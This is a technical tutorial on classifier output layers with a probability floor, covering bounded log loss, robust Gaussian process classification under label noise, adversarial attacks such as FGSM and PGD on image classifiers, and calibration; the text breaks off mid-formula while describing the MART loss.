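# Classifier output layers with a probability floor: bounded loss, adversarial inputs and calibration

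## What a probability floor is and why it bounds the loss

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, to one of a fixed list of classes. In a neural network classifier, the network usually computes one raw score for each class, and an output layer turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The most common output layer, the softmax, can give a class a probability arbitrarily close to zero. If that class is the correct one, the usual measure of error grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

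An output layer with a probability floor never gives any class less than some small fixed probability, so one wrong prediction can add only a limited amount to the loss. The idea comes from work on training data with wrong labels. Researchers later tested it on inputs that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes, but success on one of these problems does not guarantee success on the other.

### Logits, softmax and log loss

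The raw scores are the logits. With K classes and logits z₁, …, z_K, the softmax gives class k the probability

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

If three classes have logits 4, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Adding the same number to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

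Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It is also called negative log likelihood or cross-entropy, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses both names. In the example, the loss is 0.07 if the first class is correct and 4.07 if the third class is. Some papers report log likelihoods instead, which are the same numbers with the sign flipped, so −9 is worse than −2.

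To see why a confident mistake can cost any amount, write the loss in terms of the logits:

log loss = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_correct.

The sum inside the logarithm is at least as large as its largest term. The loss is therefore at least the gap between the highest logit and the logit of the correct class, and the softmax does not limit that gap. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Softmax and robust regressions* explain that, as a result, one corrupted example with an extreme input can keep a model's weights small even when many ordinary examples favour larger ones. Training also tends to widen the gaps between logits. Guo and colleagues observed that once a network classifies almost all of its training data correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence.

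A common way to adjust confidence is to divide the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. At T = 2 the example's probabilities flatten to 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. At T = 0.5 they sharpen to 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0003. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that very high temperatures lead to equal probabilities, very low ones put everything on the top class (barring ties), and no temperature changes the predicted class, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order. Temperature does not create a floor, because at any T a wide enough gap between logits still drives a probability towards zero.

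### The floor and the ceiling

If an output layer gives every class a probability of at least q, the correct class also gets at least q, so the log loss is at most −log q. We call q the floor probability and −log q the loss ceiling. With K classes, the probabilities must add up to 1, so q cannot exceed 1/K. The ceiling therefore cannot be lower than log K, the loss of a uniform guess.

There are two main ways to build a floor. Uniform mixing keeps the softmax and blends it with equal probabilities for all classes. With a mixing weight ε between 0 and 1, each probability p becomes

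(1 − ε)p + ε/K.

Because p is never negative, the resulting probability is at least ε/K, so the loss is at most log(K/ε). The Edinburgh notes give the two-class version, in which the added term is ε/2. The table below shows the three-class example with ε = 0.01, for the original logits and with the gaps between them multiplied by 2 and by 10.

| Logits | Loss if class 1 is correct, softmax | Same, with mixing | Loss if class 3 is correct, softmax | Same, with mixing |
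|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 4.07 | 3.90 |
| 8, 2, 0 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 8.00 | 5.61 |
| 40, 10, 0 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 40.00 | 5.70 |

The softmax loss for the confident mistake grows in step with the logits, while the mixed loss levels off at log 300, or 5.70. The drawback, shown in the columns for the correct prediction, is that the floor keeps the loss above zero however large the logits become.

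The robustmax discards more information. Its output depends only on which class has the highest score. That class gets probability 1 − β, and each of the others gets β/(K − 1), which is the floor if β is small. *MCMC for Variationally Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Hensman, Matthews and colleagues, 2015) used the robustmax for classification with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and here it gives each class a score with an uncertainty. The prediction averages the robustmax over that uncertainty, so the probabilities vary smoothly instead of jumping between two values. The bound still holds, because an average of numbers that are all at least β/(K − 1) is also at least β/(K − 1).

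The parameters ε and β measure slightly different things. Hernández-Lobato, Hernández-Lobato and Dupont (2011), in *Robust Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification*, began with an all-or-nothing rule, which gives probability 1 to the class with the highest score and 0 to the rest, and allowed for some labels being drawn uniformly from all the classes. A uniform draw lands on the top-scoring class one time in K, and in those cases the label agrees with the rule after all. In the robustmax, β counts only the labels that disagree with it. *Multi-class Gaussian Process Classification with Noisy Inputs* (2020) describes its error parameter in this second way, as the probability that a label has flipped to some other class. Setting the two floors equal, β/(K − 1) = ε/K, gives

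β = ε(K − 1)/K.

The probabilities of the top class then agree too, since 1 − β = 1 − ε + ε/K. With ten classes β is 0.9 times ε, but with two classes it is half of ε. The conversion holds only for an all-or-nothing rule. Uniform mixing applied to a softmax keeps the graded probabilities, which no choice of β can reproduce. The Edinburgh notes and *Multiclass classification*, part of the documentation of the software library GPflow, use the same Greek letter for the two different parameters, so the definitions in the originals are worth checking.

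The standard example has ten classes and β = 0.001. Hensman and colleagues fixed β at that value, and Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness in Gaussian Process Hybrid Deep Networks*, often did the same when they put the robustmax on top of a neural network. The probability floor is then 0.001/9, or about 0.00011, and the maximum loss is log 9,000, or about 9.1. That is almost four times the loss from a uniform guess over ten classes, which is log 10, or about 2.3. A classifier that always gave probability 0.999 to its top class would have a higher average log loss than uniform guessing if it got more than about a quarter of its inputs wrong.

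The ceiling also moves slowly as the floor changes. Making the floor ten times higher lowers the ceiling by only 2.3.

A bounded loss can lower a classifier's average log loss without changing any of its predicted classes. For example, two classifiers that make the same 50 mistakes on 1,000 test inputs have the same accuracy. If the first gives the correct class so little probability that each mistake has a loss of 20, and the second limits the loss to 9.1 per input, the mistakes add 1.0 to the first classifier's average loss and at most 0.46 to the second's. Any comparison of log loss between a softmax and a layer with a floor has to allow for this effect, particularly on difficult inputs, where confident mistakes are common.

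### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by at most r, so that the classifier gets it wrong. For images, r usually limits either the largest change to any single pixel or the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images. The pixel scale matters when comparing papers, because a change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a change of 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1 that Bradshaw and colleagues used.

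Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after an attack of a stated kind and size. The figure means little without the kind and size. In the three attacks that matter most for classifiers with a floor, the attacker has full access to the model.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss. It then moves every pixel by r in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. They designed the method to be fast, not to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

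Iterated gradient attacks change the input in small steps, computing a new gradient for each one. If a step takes the input outside the allowed region, the attack moves it back inside before computing the next gradient. The best-known version is projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many random points around each input.

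*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reverses the problem with an attack that looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the predicted class. The attack minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty, which stays positive until the wrong class has the highest logit. It searches for the penalty weight that gives the closest successful example, so its results include the distance from the original input as well as the success rate.

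Adversarial examples produce confident mistakes, and a floor limits the loss on these. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with r = 0.25 against a network without special protection. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The correct class therefore received at most 2.4% on average, so the mean log loss on those mistakes was at least 3.7, compared with 2.3 for a uniform guess. A floor could cap the worst of these losses without correcting any of the wrong answers.

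FGSM and the usual form of PGD follow the gradient of the loss, which depends on the output layer. A new output layer can therefore weaken these attacks without removing any adversarial examples. In this effect, called gradient masking, the attack fails because the gradients are no longer useful to it, and the failure can be mistaken for robustness. Carlini and Wagner built their preferred penalty from logits, not softmax probabilities. An attacker can do the same against a network with uniform mixing and so ignore the floor.

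For this reason a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and Wagner noted that attacks give only an upper limit on robustness, and that this limit is of little use if the attacks are poor. Even for a single model, measured robustness depends heavily on the attacker. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks with full access to the network, but more than 64% against weaker attacks without that access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, and calls for tests with attacks adapted to each defence.

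### Calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the predicted class. The classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often its predictions are correct. In Guo and colleagues' example, about 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences with weights for the size of the bins:

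ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m. Say 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 400 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, which is 0.07.

A floor can bound the log loss and still leave a classifier with a poor ECE. A robustmax with β = 0.001 and one fixed score per class gives a confidence of 0.999 on every input, whether easy or hard. If it is right 90% of the time, its ECE is a poor 0.099, even though the log loss on a single mistake is never more than 9.1. The floor keeps the probability of the correct class above zero, but it does not make the remaining probabilities accurate, and it can prevent a classifier from assigning a probability of 1 when certainty is justified.

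### What to ask of a floor

Every design with a floor raises the questions of whether the floor changes which inputs the classifier gets wrong, how to choose the floor's size, and how the floor affects calibration.

Uniform mixing multiplies the difference between any two class probabilities by 1 − ε and keeps their order, so adding it to a trained network changes no predictions on clean or adversarial inputs. The robustmax also keeps the top class on top as long as β is below (K − 1)/K. A floor can therefore affect predictions only through training, where the altered loss may lead to different weights. Finding out whether those weights resist attack requires experiments.

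The size of the floor can come from an assumption about how many labels are wrong, from convention, or from the data. Choosing the value 0.001 means assuming that one label in a thousand disagrees with the best possible rule. That may be reasonable for clean images of digits, but it is hard to defend where the classes overlap and even the best possible rule would often be wrong. The choice also affects calibration, because the parameter that sets the floor also sets the classifier's highest possible confidence, which is 1 − β for the robustmax and 1 − ε(K − 1)/K for uniform mixing.

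## A model that allows for wrong labels

Uniform mixing follows from the assumption that training labels are occasionally unrelated to their inputs, and was not originally a way to limit the loss. Under this assumption, the floor ε/K is the probability that a label is chosen at random and happens to be a particular class.

### The hidden choice behind each label

The University of Edinburgh's *A robust logistic regression model*, a newer version of the course notes on robust regression, sets out this assumption for two classes, and the same steps work for K classes. Each training example has a hidden binary variable m. With probability 1 − ε, m is 1 and the label is drawn from the classifier's probabilities. With probability ε, m is 0 and the label is drawn uniformly at random from the K classes, whatever the input.

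If we knew m for every example, we could drop the examples with m = 0 and fit the rest as usual. Nobody observes m, so we have to sum over its two possible values. Let p be the softmax probability of the label y that appears in the data. Then

P(y) = P(m = 1)·P(y | m = 1) + P(m = 0)·P(y | m = 0) = (1 − ε)p + ε/K.

The new training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Setting ε to zero gives the ordinary log loss. The corruption process is made up, but as the notes point out, standard logistic regression makes the stronger assumption that ε is exactly zero.

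### What happens to the gradient

Training follows the gradient of the log probability with respect to the classifier's weights. Only p depends on those weights, so

∇ log((1 − ε)p + ε/K) = (1 − ε)∇p / ((1 − ε)p + ε/K).

Since ∇p equals p times ∇ log p, the right-hand side is the ordinary gradient ∇ log p multiplied by a single number,

w = (1 − ε)p / ((1 − ε)p + ε/K).

The numerator of w is the probability that m = 1 and the model produces the observed label. The denominator is the total probability of that label, whether it comes from the classifier or the random draw. By Bayes' rule, w is therefore the posterior probability that the label is genuine, meaning that it came from the classifier. Each example counts in proportion to this probability.

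The table shows the effect for ten classes and ε = 0.01. The last two columns give the size of the gradient on the labelled class's logit, which is 1 − p for the softmax and w(1 − p) with mixing.

| Softmax probability of the label, p | Weight w | Gradient, softmax | Gradient, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.908 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
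| 0.001 | 0.497 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.090 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.00001 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With a plain softmax, the worse the model's prediction for an example, the more that example influences training. With mixing, this influence peaks when p is about 0.03 and shrinks as p falls further. At p = 0.001, the floor probability here, the label is about as likely to be a random draw as a genuine one. When p is far below that, the example has almost no effect on training.

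In logistic regression, the input also multiplies the gradient, so one extreme input can do a lot of damage. With a single input feature and a model weight of 1, a wrongly labelled example at x = 20 has an ordinary gradient of size 20. With ε = 0.01, the size drops below 0.00001, because p shrinks exponentially as x grows, while the factor x grows only linearly.

The weight w depends on the classifier's current predictions. When all K classes have equal probability, w is 1 − ε for every example. As the classifier grows confident, it gives less weight to examples whose labels contradict its predictions, and it can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on an unusual input. The loss is also no longer convex for logistic regression, so an optimiser can settle in a poor solution. The Edinburgh notes suggest starting from weights fitted with ε at or near zero. They present the model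 mainly as an exercise in deriving a new method from a probabilistic assumption, and in an earlier version the writer remarks that they had not seen it widely used for general machine learning.

### Errors near the boundary and errors far from it

The same idea appeared earlier in the Gaussian process literature. A Gaussian process classifier that assigns each input to the class with the highest score has to account for labels that break this rule. Girolami and Rogers (2006) used the multinomial probit, which adds Gaussian noise to the scores before comparing them. This noise can easily flip a label when two scores are close, but almost never does when one score is far ahead.

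Kim and Ghahramani, in *Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification with the EM-EP Algorithm* (2006), listed a "noisy threshold" as an alternative for two classes. The class favoured by the score function gets probability 1 − β and the other gets β, however large the score. This is the robustmax with K = 2. They described β as a model of labelling errors but set it to zero in their two-class experiments. Their version for several classes gives β to every class except the top one, but they dropped β again before deriving the algorithm. With more than two classes, those probabilities add up to more than 1, and dividing β by K − 1 fixes this.

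They also gave separate prediction formulas for test points whose labels might be wrong and for test points whose labels are certainly right. Only the first formula has a floor. If the floor represents clerical error, it applies to the recorded label and is not needed to predict the true class.

In *Outlier Robust Gaussian Process Classification* (2008), Kim and Ghahramani learnt the parameter β from the data. They distinguished ambiguous examples near a class boundary, which people label inconsistently, from outliers far from any boundary, which come from labelling mistakes or gross errors in measuring the input. In an artificial problem with 40 training points, two of them mislabelled, learning β reduced the test error rate to 2.4%, from 7.1% with β set to zero.

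Their test on real data was less conclusive. They took New Thyroid, a medical dataset with 215 examples, reduced it to two classes and changed up to 15% of the training labels. With 15% changed, the average error was 6.9% for the robust classifier and 8.2% for the standard one. With no labels changed, the robust classifier did worse, at 4.5% against 3.7%. These are averages over ten random splits, with standard errors of roughly 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points, so either difference could be due to chance. Choosing between the two classifiers by how well each explained the training data gave an average error of 3.7% with clean labels and 6.9% with 15% changed. Kim and Ghahramani left the extension to several classes as an open problem because their approximation did not carry over easily.

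### The 2011 classifier

Hernández-Lobato and colleagues supplied that extension by attaching a hidden indicator to every training example. If the indicator is 0, the label follows the all-or-nothing rule, which replaces the softmax here. If it is 1, the example is an outlier and its label is drawn uniformly at random. The indicator is the earlier hidden choice m with the coding reversed.

Because of the all-or-nothing rule, the likelihood takes a very simple form. Write ε for the probability that an example is an outlier. An example that the score functions classify correctly contributes 1 − ε + ε/K, and one that they get wrong contributes ε/K. For n training examples with e errors, the likelihood is

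(1 − ε + ε/K)^(n − e) · (ε/K)^e.

The score functions affect this expression only through e. With three classes and ε = 0.1, each additional error divides the likelihood by 28, whether the example lies just across a boundary or far inside another class's region.

With Gaussian noise on the scores, the loss from a wrong label grows with the gap between the scores. Suppose there are two classes and the noise in the gap has standard deviation s. A label on the wrong side of the boundary has a log loss of 3.8 if the gap is 2s, 15 if it is 5s and 53 if it is 10s. Training can reduce such a loss by bending the score functions around the mislabelled point, which is overfitting, or by raising the noise level everywhere, which blurs every boundary. In the robust model with the values above, a wrong label has a loss of 3.4 at any distance from the boundary. The Gaussian process prior favours smooth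 functions, so the classifier can keep a simple boundary despite that loss.

Exact calculation is intractable, so Hernández-Lobato and colleagues used expectation propagation, which replaces each difficult factor with a simpler one, Gaussian for the scores and a single probability for each indicator. It then refines each simple factor by temporarily restoring the exact one and matching averages and variances. Computation time grows with the cube of the number of training examples, which restricted the experiments to small datasets. They gave ε a prior with mean 0.1 and inferred it along with everything else. Unlike the 2006 formula for labels that are certain, their predictions keep the floor, which equals the estimated ε divided by K.

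### How well it worked

The experiments used four datasets: New Thyroid (with its original three classes), Wine (three), Glass (six) and SVMguide2 (three). Hernández-Lobato and colleagues split each one at random 100 times, with two thirds for training. They then redrew the labels of 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training examples uniformly from all classes. Some redrawn labels match the original, so with three classes, a 20% rate makes only about 13% of the training labels wrong.

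The two competing classifiers were the standard one, which models exceptions with Gaussian noise on the scores, and one by Wauthier and Jordan (2010), whose score functions have heavier tails than a Gaussian process. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that large classes do not dominate.

| Dataset | Redrawn labels | Robust | Gaussian noise | Heavy tails |
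|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Thyroid | 0% | 94.2 | 93.9 | 90.0 |
| New Thyroid | 20% | 89.5 | 85.9 | 85.7 |
| Wine | 0% | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| Wine | 20% | 96.6 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Glass | 0% | 65.2 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| Glass | 20% | 59.7 | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| SVMguide2 | 0% | 76.3 | 74.6 | 72.8 |
| SVMguide2 | 20% | 72.8 | 71.4 | 67.5 |

The robust classifier did at least as well as the other two classifiers in every comparison. Its lead over the Gaussian-noise classifier was statistically significant at every noise level on Glass and SVMguide2, at 5% and above on New Thyroid, and only at 20% on Wine. The heavy-tailed classifier did worst throughout, but this is weak evidence about heavy tails because it relied on a different approximation that other work had found to be weaker.

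The results support the idea, but I would not read the whole lead as tolerance of the injected errors.

On New Thyroid, the robust classifier lost 4.7 points when 20% of the labels were redrawn, and the Gaussian-noise classifier lost 8.0. Their respective losses were 5.5 and 5.1 points on Glass, and 3.5 and 3.2 on SVMguide2. On those two datasets, the robust classifier was already ahead with clean labels, and the added noise did not widen the gap. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues interpreted its lead with clean labels on Glass as a sign that the dataset already contained outliers.

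They then fitted the classifier to all of Glass and computed the posterior probability that each example was an outlier, which corresponds to 1 − w in the softmax version. This probability was above one half for seven examples. The robust classifier misclassified these seven every time they fell in a test set. The Gaussian-noise classifier also misclassified six of them every time, and the seventh 92% of the time. The heavy-tailed classifier had an error rate of 84% on that seventh example. The indicators therefore pick out examples that are hard for all three methods. This doesn't show that their labels are wrong, because a correctly labelled but untypical piece of glass would give the same result. Finding suspect labels has since become a separate task, and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that many detection methods still come from work on robust training.

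The main experiments also gave the robust classifier an advantage, because the injected errors came from exactly the process it assumes. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues also tested three other noise scenarios, and those results favoured their method too. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) contrasts uniform errors with errors that depend on the true class or on the individual input, and describes the latter two as more realistic. For example, an annotator is more likely to mistake a wolf for a husky than for an unrelated object.

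A more general model uses a table of probabilities P(i, j) that true class i is labeled j, as in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026). The probability of seeing label j is then the sum of p_i·P(i, j) over all classes i. Its floor is the smallest entry in column j, which is zero if some class is never mislabeled as j. The guarantee of a bounded loss therefore holds only if any class can be mistaken for any other.

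Balanced accuracy also does not show whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that minimising symmetric losses, a different family that also tolerates wrong labels, need not recover the true class probabilities. The proof does not cover the mixed likelihood, which is not symmetric, but it shows that good accuracy after training on noisy labels does not establish that a model's confidence is reliable.

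### From hidden indicators to the robustmax

In *MCMC for Variationally Sparse Gaussian Processes*, Hensman and colleagues credited the robustmax to Girolami and Rogers, Kim and Ghahramani, and the 2011 classifier. They dropped the explicit indicators and kept only the two output probabilities. Following Girolami and Rogers, they noted that adding a small term to the diagonal of the covariance function, which amounts to independent noise on each score, restores the probit's soft boundaries. A classifier can therefore use the extra term to tolerate ambiguity near a boundary and β to tolerate mistakes far from it.

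Their training objective handles an outlier in a slightly different way from uniform mixing. Let π be the probability, under the uncertainty in the scores, that the labelled class has the highest score. The objective averages the log probability over that uncertainty, which gives

π log(1 − β) + (1 − π) log(β/(K − 1)).

The published formula has log β in the first term, which is evidently a slip. The corrected formula is a straight line in π, so no factor like w appears. An extreme outlier still has little influence, because small changes in the scores barely affect π when the labelled class scores far below the leading class.

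The larger change was that Hensman and colleagues trained on MNIST instead of a few hundred examples. They summarised the data with 500 representative points and reached 98.04% accuracy on the test digits. The experiment tested their approximation method on a clean benchmark. They did not inject label errors or compare β = 0.001 with other values, so the result does not show that the floor contributed to the accuracy.

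### A wrong label is not an altered input

All of this work concerns faults in the training labels. The assumptions behind the floor are a poor fit for adversarial examples, which are faults in test inputs.

In the Edinburgh model, the choice to corrupt a label is independent of both the input and the classifier's weights. That independence is what makes the sum over m so simple. An attacker with access to the model violates it completely, since the attack consists of choosing an input according to the weights. The protection also works at a different time. During training, w compares a label with the classifier's opinion and discounts the label if the two disagree strongly. A deployed classifier receives an input without a label, so there is nothing to discount, and it simply predicts the class with the highest score. (The weight does reappear if an attacker follows the gradient of the mixed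 loss, but there it weakens the attacker's signal and leaves the decision boundary where it was.)

Allowing for faulty inputs requires a different model. In the Edinburgh notes, Murray and Onken (2020) set a hard exercise in which the reader assumes that the labels are right and the inputs are noisy, writes down the likelihood, and considers whether it could be computed. The computation is difficult because the hidden quantity is now the entire true input instead of the binary variable m, so the sum over m becomes an integral over every input that might have produced the observed one.

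*Multi-class Gaussian Process Classification with Noisy Inputs* addresses that problem with approximations. One method treats the true input as unknown and infers it. Another uses the slope of the score functions to convert noise in the input into noise in the scores. The classifiers already had a floor to allow for flipped labels, but they still needed these separate methods to handle noisy inputs. On the test data, the methods improved the log likelihood but left the error rate about the same. They also deal only with random measurement error, such as the uncertainty in readings from a gamma-ray telescope. An attacker looks for the worst input within reach, and a classifier that copes with typical noise may still fail on that input.

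The two faults do occur together in adversarial training, which trains a network on altered inputs but keeps their original labels. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that this creates label noise, because an alteration can distort what an image shows so much that the original label no longer fits. A floor might help with those cases. But w does not distinguish them from altered images that are still correctly labeled and that the network gets badly wrong, which are the most important examples for adversarial training.

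## Adding a floor to an ordinary softmax classifier under attack

Adding uniform mixing to a trained softmax network takes one line of code and doesn't change the logits. Simple algebra gives its exact effect on an attack. The effect of training with the floor is harder to predict, and most of the evidence comes from related methods.

### One attacked image

With ten classes and ε = 0.01, the floor probability is 0.001 and the loss ceiling is log 1,000, or 6.91. An attacker alters an image of a 4 in small steps until the network classifies it as a 9, then continues altering it. The table shows, as the attack proceeds, the softmax probability p of the true class and the weight w by which mixing multiplies the gradient.

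| p for the true class | Predicted digit | Log loss, softmax | Log loss, with mixing | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.999 |
| 0.45 | 4, barely | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 4.61 | 4.52 | 0.908 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 6.91 | 6.22 | 0.497 |
| 0.000001 | 9 | 13.82 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

In the last row the floor halves the loss, from 13.8 to 6.9, but the network still classifies the image as a 9. If nearly all the remaining probability is on the 9, mixing lowers its probability from almost 1 to about 0.991, far above that of any other class.

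### Why the predicted class cannot change

Write q for a probability after mixing. For any two classes i and j,

q_i − q_j = (1 − ε)p_i + ε/K − (1 − ε)p_j − ε/K = (1 − ε)(p_i − p_j).

Since ε is less than 1, the two differences have the same sign, so the floor doesn't change which class is ahead or break ties. This holds for every input, including any an attacker could produce.

For any image and size limit r, the network with the floor misclassifies exactly the same altered versions of the image within r as the network without it. Robust accuracy against the best possible attack is the share of test images with no misclassified version within r, so the floor doesn't change it, for any r and any way of measuring the size of a change.

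Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack could still rise after someone adds the floor, if the new loss made the attack less effective. A quick check is to run the attack on the original network, save the altered images and use them to test the network with the floor. It will misclassify every image on which the attack succeeded.

### The attacker's gradient

The weight w, derived earlier for training, also applies to the gradient with respect to the input, and it rises with p. As long as the network still gets the image right, the true class has the highest probability, and the highest of K probabilities is at least 1/K. At p = 1/K, w is 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the gradient therefore keeps at least 99% of its size until the label flips. The collapse to 0.001 comes only when the attacker has already won and is pushing the image further into the wrong class. So a floor on a softmax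 does not by itself mask gradients before an ordinary attack succeeds. (Extreme confidence in the right class can do so, with or without a floor.)

The collapse of the gradient makes no difference to the most common attacks. The PGD step, as given in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025), uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and so does FGSM. The floor multiplies the gradient by a positive number, which leaves the signs unchanged. From the same starting point, PGD therefore takes the same steps on the mixed loss as on the ordinary log loss and produces the same altered image, apart from rounding errors. The two losses also rise and fall together, so an attack that shortens its steps when the loss stops rising would shorten them at the same moments with either loss.

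Targeted attacks, which try to push the image into one chosen wrong class, are an exception. They often lower the log loss of the target class, so p is the target's probability, which may be tiny at the start. If it is 0.000001, w starts at about 0.001. The gradient still points in the right direction, so sign-based steps still work, but an attack that moves in proportion to the raw gradient would barely start. Rounding can make this worse. If a program computes the softmax probability before adding the floor, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly zero once the logits are more than about 100 apart, and the gradient becomes zero too.

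An attacker can avoid all of this by working from the logits. If only the output probabilities q are available, the attacker can recover the softmax probabilities by computing p = (q − ε/K)/(1 − ε), provided q is given to enough decimal places. The logarithms of the recovered values are the logits up to a constant.

Attacks on the logits are also stronger than attacks on log loss, which matters for any test of a floor. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) compared losses for a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using adversarially trained networks with ordinary output layers. On one CIFAR-10 network, the attack on log loss left a robust accuracy of 70.3%. An attack on the gap between logits, divided by the spread of the top logits so that rescaling has no effect, left 68.2%. Repeating a logit attack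 for several target classes lowered it to 67.3%. On a CIFAR-100 network (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes), the log-loss attack left 44.1% and the targeted logit attack 38.8%. An evaluation that used only log loss would therefore have overstated the robust accuracy of these networks by three to five points, even without a floor.

### An adversarial example that log loss misses

Part of the reason is that a classifier can have a high log loss on an image and still classify it correctly. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives the true class of one altered image a probability of 0.11 and every other class 0.10 or less. For another altered image, it gives the true class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. Only the second image fools the classifier. But the log loss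 is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximises log loss picks the first and misses the adversarial example.

Robey and colleagues also built an actual classifier with this problem. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three classes with logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The starting point is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the point up to 0.8 in any direction. The log loss is highest after a move straight up to (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the loss is 0.97, but the classifier is still right. A diagonal move to about (0.57, −0.43) gives logits of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly picks the third class, although the loss is only 0.92.

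A floor neither causes nor fixes this problem. The mixed loss is an increasing function of the log loss, so both rank any two altered images in the same order. With ε = 0.01, the losses in the ten-class example become 2.21 and 0.72, and the attacker still picks the wrong image. Robey and colleagues' attack avoids the problem by maximising the amount by which a wrong class's logit exceeds the true class's. It does this for each wrong class in turn and keeps the best result. On nine of the strongest published CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of this attack came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks that runs for much longer.

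### A bounded loss inside adversarial training

There is little reason to expect a floor to change robust accuracy much in ordinary training on clean labels. Once the network classifies a training image correctly, w is at least 1 − ε, so almost all of the gradient remains. The floor also doesn't stop the logits from growing, because the mixed loss is still lowest when the true class has all the softmax probability.

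Adversarial training is a more interesting case, because it deliberately produces inputs that the network gets badly wrong. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, training looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average over training examples of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here δ is the change to the input x, y is the label, f_θ gives the network's output and L is the loss. The inner maximization is the attack, which PGD usually approximates. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the altered inputs.

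Adding a floor to the inner loss doesn't change a sign-based attack, but in the outer loss, w scales each altered input's influence on the weights. For example, a batch might contain three altered images whose true classes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.00001. With ordinary log loss, the gradients on the true-class logits have sizes of 0.40, 0.95 and 1.00, so the third image contributes 43% of the total. With mixing at ε = 0.01, the sizes are 0.40, 0.93 and 0.01, so the third image contributes less than 1%, and the network learns almost nothing from the image on which the attack worked best.

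How often this happens depends on how small p gets. When training starts from random weights, p is initially near 1/K and the floor hardly matters. When it starts from a network trained only on clean images, a strong attack may push p far below 0.001 on most images, and the mixed loss would then provide very little gradient.

Researchers disagree about whether to discount these inputs, and have tried both discounting them and giving them more weight. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, argued for giving hard examples more weight. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and picked out the 13% of training images that it got wrong even without an attack. Then they retrained the network, leaving those images unaltered and attacking the rest as before. Robust accuracy dropped sharply. It dropped only slightly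 when they instead left unaltered an equally large set of images that the network had got right.

Their method, MART, replaces the log loss with a larger one. With x′ for the altered input, the loss on each example is

−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max_{k≠y} p_k(x′)) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x)).

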